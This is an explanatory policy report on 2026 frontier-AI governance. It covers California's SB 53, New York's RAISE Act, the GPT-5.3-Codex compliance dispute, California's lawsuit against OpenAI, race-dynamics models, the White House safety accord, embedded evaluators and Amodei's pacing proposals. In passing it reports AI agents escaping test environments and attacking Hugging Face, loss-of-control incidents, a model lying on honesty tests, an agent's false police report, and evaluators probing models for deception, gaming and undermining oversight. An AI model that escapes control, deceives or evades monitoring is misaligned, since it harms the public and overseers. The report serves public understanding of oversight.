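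The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring had used this channel and their warning had qualified, the directors would have heard about it too, but they would not have had to delay anything.

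California's maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Gallagher considers this too small to deter the largest companies. Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion when Gallagher's article was written. At $20 billion a year, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes, and a European fine of 3 percent would be $600 million.

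Suppose a company would gain $50 million by releasing a model a month before its safeguards are ready, and it sees a 20 percent chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine is $200,000 in California and $120 million in Europe, so only the European fine would outweigh the gain. A company might still obey SB 53 to avoid bad publicity and a court case that could make its internal emails public, which may well harm it more than the fine would.

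### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The state revised it to follow SB 53 closely, but companies have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and penalties for repeated violations are higher. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has tested it yet.

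| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable since | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Resources for safety | "Appropriate," under the Code | No requirement | No requirement |
| Usual time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

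### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused the company of violating that framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute as a possible first test of the law.

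According to the Midas Project, the framework requires a model with this rating to have safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group found no sign that OpenAI had implemented the required safeguards before the release.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has High cyber capabilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

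The Midas Project reads the rule as depending on the High rating alone, while OpenAI reads it as depending on the model's autonomy, which OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure. The two sides also disagree about how autonomous the model is. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's reading, which requires both conditions, makes some sense because a model that can hack but can't act alone for long is less likely to cause trouble on its own initiative. But the company explained this condition only when it released the model, and its explanation made the release permissible. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, didn't find the text ambiguous. Gallagher reports that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI could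 have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework first, which SB 53 allows.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action over the model since. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time of failing to publish promised risk assessments for its latest models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

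Numerical rules don't prevent such disputes either. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. California has no independent body that can settle such questions before a release, so the company's interpretation stands until the attorney general challenges it in court.

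### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that his office had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September.

The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as legal grounds. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The page doesn't list SB 53, which is understandable, since the attack probably fell outside that law's reporting duty, and the older laws also allow a court to order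 changes in how OpenAI runs its tests.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it was testing dangerous models in an insecure environment and missing signs that they had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

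OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has a point about other companies. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. But other companies having the same problem doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled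 people about how closely it was watching.

That charge is probably the stronger of the state's two claims, because OpenAI has admitted that it monitored these tests less closely than much of its other work. The state would still have to show that the company's public statements were misleading. Public nuisance looks harder to prove because it concerns the rights of the whole community, and Hugging Face found that the attackers had accessed only five customer datasets. The state therefore emphasizes the danger from future tests.

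The state wants the court to end the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and charge each defendant $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person deceived as a separate violation, which would bring the total to $5 billion if a million users were misled.

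For OpenAI's safety work, the court orders could matter more than the money. A judge could require the company to monitor its tests in a particular way and could punish it for disobeying, which no official can do under SB 53. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of the claims as of early December 2026, and a case this complicated could easily take years, by which time OpenAI will have trained several more generations of models.

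## The 2026 White House accord and attempts to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, which was Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its promise to pause. An agreement among the leading companies could solve that problem, but each would have a reason to break it. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a joint safety accord at the White House. It commits them to outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they build more capable AI.

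### Why companies cut safety when they race

Take two companies, A and B, racing to build a system worth $20 billion to whoever finishes first. The loser earns nothing. If both spend fully on safety, each has an even chance of winning and the system works as intended. A company that cuts its safety spending beats a careful rival 80 percent of the time, but its system then has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the profit. The table shows what each company can expect to earn, in billions of dollars:

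| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 11.2 |
| A cuts safety | A 11.2, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

A and B each earn more by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut. Each then expects to earn 7 billion instead of 10 billion, and everyone else faces a 30 percent chance of disaster.

A promise to be careful doesn't change these numbers unless there is a penalty for breaking it. If A were sure to be fined $2 billion for cutting, it would stay careful as long as it trusted B, because cutting would earn it only $9.2 billion. But if A suspected B of cheating, it would still cut, because it would earn $5 billion after the fine, compared with $4 billion for staying careful. The fine has to exceed $3 billion to keep A careful in both cases, or $6 billion if inspectors catch only half the cheats.

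Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out a more general version with any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

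In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set to 1, which means that a team that takes no precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

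| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous with more teams and safer with less enmity between them. Less obviously, it is also more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Real AI companies publish test scores with every release, so they have a fairly good idea of who is close.

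These percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything, that precautions always reduce speed, and that the teams race only once and make no agreements. In reality, several companies sell competing models, and some safety work helps sales because customers want agents that attackers can't hijack. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them chances to build trust or retaliate. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging projects and agreeing not to race to the bottom.

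### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' first lasting attempt at cooperation. Amazon and Meta joined later. In October 2023, the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists, to pay outside researchers for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

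The fund's starting sum is useful to a university laboratory but very small for the companies. It would have covered about half a day of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute, which was about $19 million a day.

The Forum's members have also compared methods and largely converged on a common threshold for biological risk. This kind of cooperation works because companies lose little by it. They can share a testing method or give to a fund without delaying their next model, and the Forum doesn't tell them when to stop.

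### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the signatures of President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after deployment. The company should also make sure its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
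2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

These layers might have helped OpenAI before the July attack. An internal team would have been responsible for checking whether the company was monitoring its tests, and directors would have received the findings. The third layer is firmer than the Seoul commitments, which left outside assessment optional.

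The accord has no penalty, enforcer or deadline. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the job were done.

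A moral obligation can still have some force, because breaking it is embarrassing if the public finds out. The *New York Times* published its account of the ignored warnings at OpenAI on the day of the signing, months after the employees sent them.

The six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, or any Chinese or European developer.

The companies have since added some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This is progress, since anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access to be useful.

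### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding evaluators inside a company is the most demanding form of outside audit. In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whatever its competitors did. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Nolan (2026) covered the announcement on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. That day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give evaluators the same kind of access.

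Anthropic has carried out much of this. Besides the METR team in its offices, it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, though METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but can't weigh it themselves. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

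OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their terms:

- *Apollo Research.* Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for models that try to undermine their own alignment or human control over them, and ask whether training encourages this and whether monitors could detect it. They can publicly explain the limits on their work.
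- *Transluce.* Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well these catch deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.

These are good questions, and the right to describe the limits is valuable. But access under the pilot ends after six weeks, a limit employees don't normally have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he praises the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to more.

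Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The programme probably does fulfil the accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. Any joint promise carries this risk. Six companies will usually agree on something weaker than the most careful of them would do, and any of them can then use the weaker text as its standard.

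Companies and officials also disagree about which evaluators to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people worry about AI. A consulting firm like Accenture is less open to that criticism, but it may know less about frontier models, and it has more commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies.

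### Amodei's plan for pacing

Outside evaluators can tell whether a company follows its rules, but they don't slow AI development by themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the idea as short on specifics and loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

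Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents working together on something nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

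Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: embedding evaluators, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress for companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

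Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within two days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks are more guarded. Both take competitors' actions into account, so the companies seem willing to slow down mainly if the others do.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would apply to all of them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its five parts:

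1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A new model that is much more capable has to wait before it can help build its successors, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
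5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal use would fill a gap in current American policy, which focuses on releases. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any such law.

Anthropic has taken two voluntary steps in the meantime. After training a model, it waits 14 days before letting the model do research on improving future ones. It also moved the training of its next model from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

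### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. Suppose the next model takes six months of work at the old model's speed, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes four months. With a three-month wait, the company does half the work at the old speed and the rest in two months, finishing after five months, one month later than without the wait.

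If the new model tripled the speed of research, the same wait would delay research by two months. Waiting periods therefore become more effective as AI does more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, for a scenario in which companies keep up the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over research.

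| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Even the longer wait gives researchers much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for, so most of the time would have to come from his fifth principle, which is also the vaguest. Postponing one training run by about six weeks gains even less time. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

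This is because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits. In his earlier article on compute disclosure, Lifland calls the result a "software overhang," in which better methods pile up unused and progress can jump when training resumes. Another company or country could also steal the methods in the meantime. Still, six extra weeks to secure a model's weights may be worthwhile even if they hardly change when anything else happens.

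### Objections to slowing down

Some people think slowing down is a mistake because AI's benefits are large and America has to stay ahead. The Trump administration took this view in its 2025 plan, which Klare quotes as describing "a race to achieve global dominance." Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own estimate a one-year delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, but he still thinks the extra safety justifies the delay.

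Others suspect the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which a company with a lead might want. A limit that froze the current ranking would benefit Anthropic. The suspicion is less plausible for some other proposals, such as a waiting period for only the most capable models, which would delay the leaders and let followers catch up.

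A more practical objection is that nobody could enforce a slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* supports the warning but argues that Anthropic has understated the barriers to controlling the technology. Even a waiting period is hard to check, because a company could run the new model on hidden chips or disguise its research as a customer's work. Lifland concludes that almost any form of pacing first requires verified disclosure of companies' computing power, which isn't yet in place.

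Critics on the other side think Amodei asks for too little. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's broader "Race to the Top" strategy of showing that safe practices are possible and pushing competitors to copy them. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Mowshowitz likes this but replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes others race too.

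The evaluator pledges support both men's views. Altman copied Anthropic's promise almost immediately, which is the effect Amodei describes, but OpenAI then delivered a weaker version.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually share a fix for a security flaw. But an agreement not to train larger models before June would limit what customers can buy, and a court might treat it much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

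The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after his essay. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). That looks hard to prove from speeches alone, since companies may reach the same view separately. But the lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks.

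Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals, and much safety cooperation is probably legal already.

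Guidance is likely to be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports. It protects companies less if they agree on pace, because it covers only what regulators will do, and private customers could still sue. The White House's approval may not help either. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave the companies no immunity. A law that set the pace would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need to agree with its competitors.

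### China

American companies can't slow down for long by themselves without losing their lead over Chinese developers. If they are eight months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese developers continue at full speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month and all of it after 16 months. If Chinese progress also falls to three quarters of its normal speed, the lead lasts 32 months.

Amodei wants something like the second case. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American models. Lifland thinks even this wouldn't provide enough time, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may still be good.

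After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his second essay. The channel could matter a great deal if a model escaped from a company in one country to a data centre in the other.

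Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found that no written statement from the talks included this.

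Neither government appears to have published a limit on training, a definition of the incidents it must report to the other, or a way to inspect the other's chips. An agreement to slow down would need at least the training limit and a way to inspect chips. The incident channel needs only the definition, and the two governments could test the channel with a drill before they agree on anything else.
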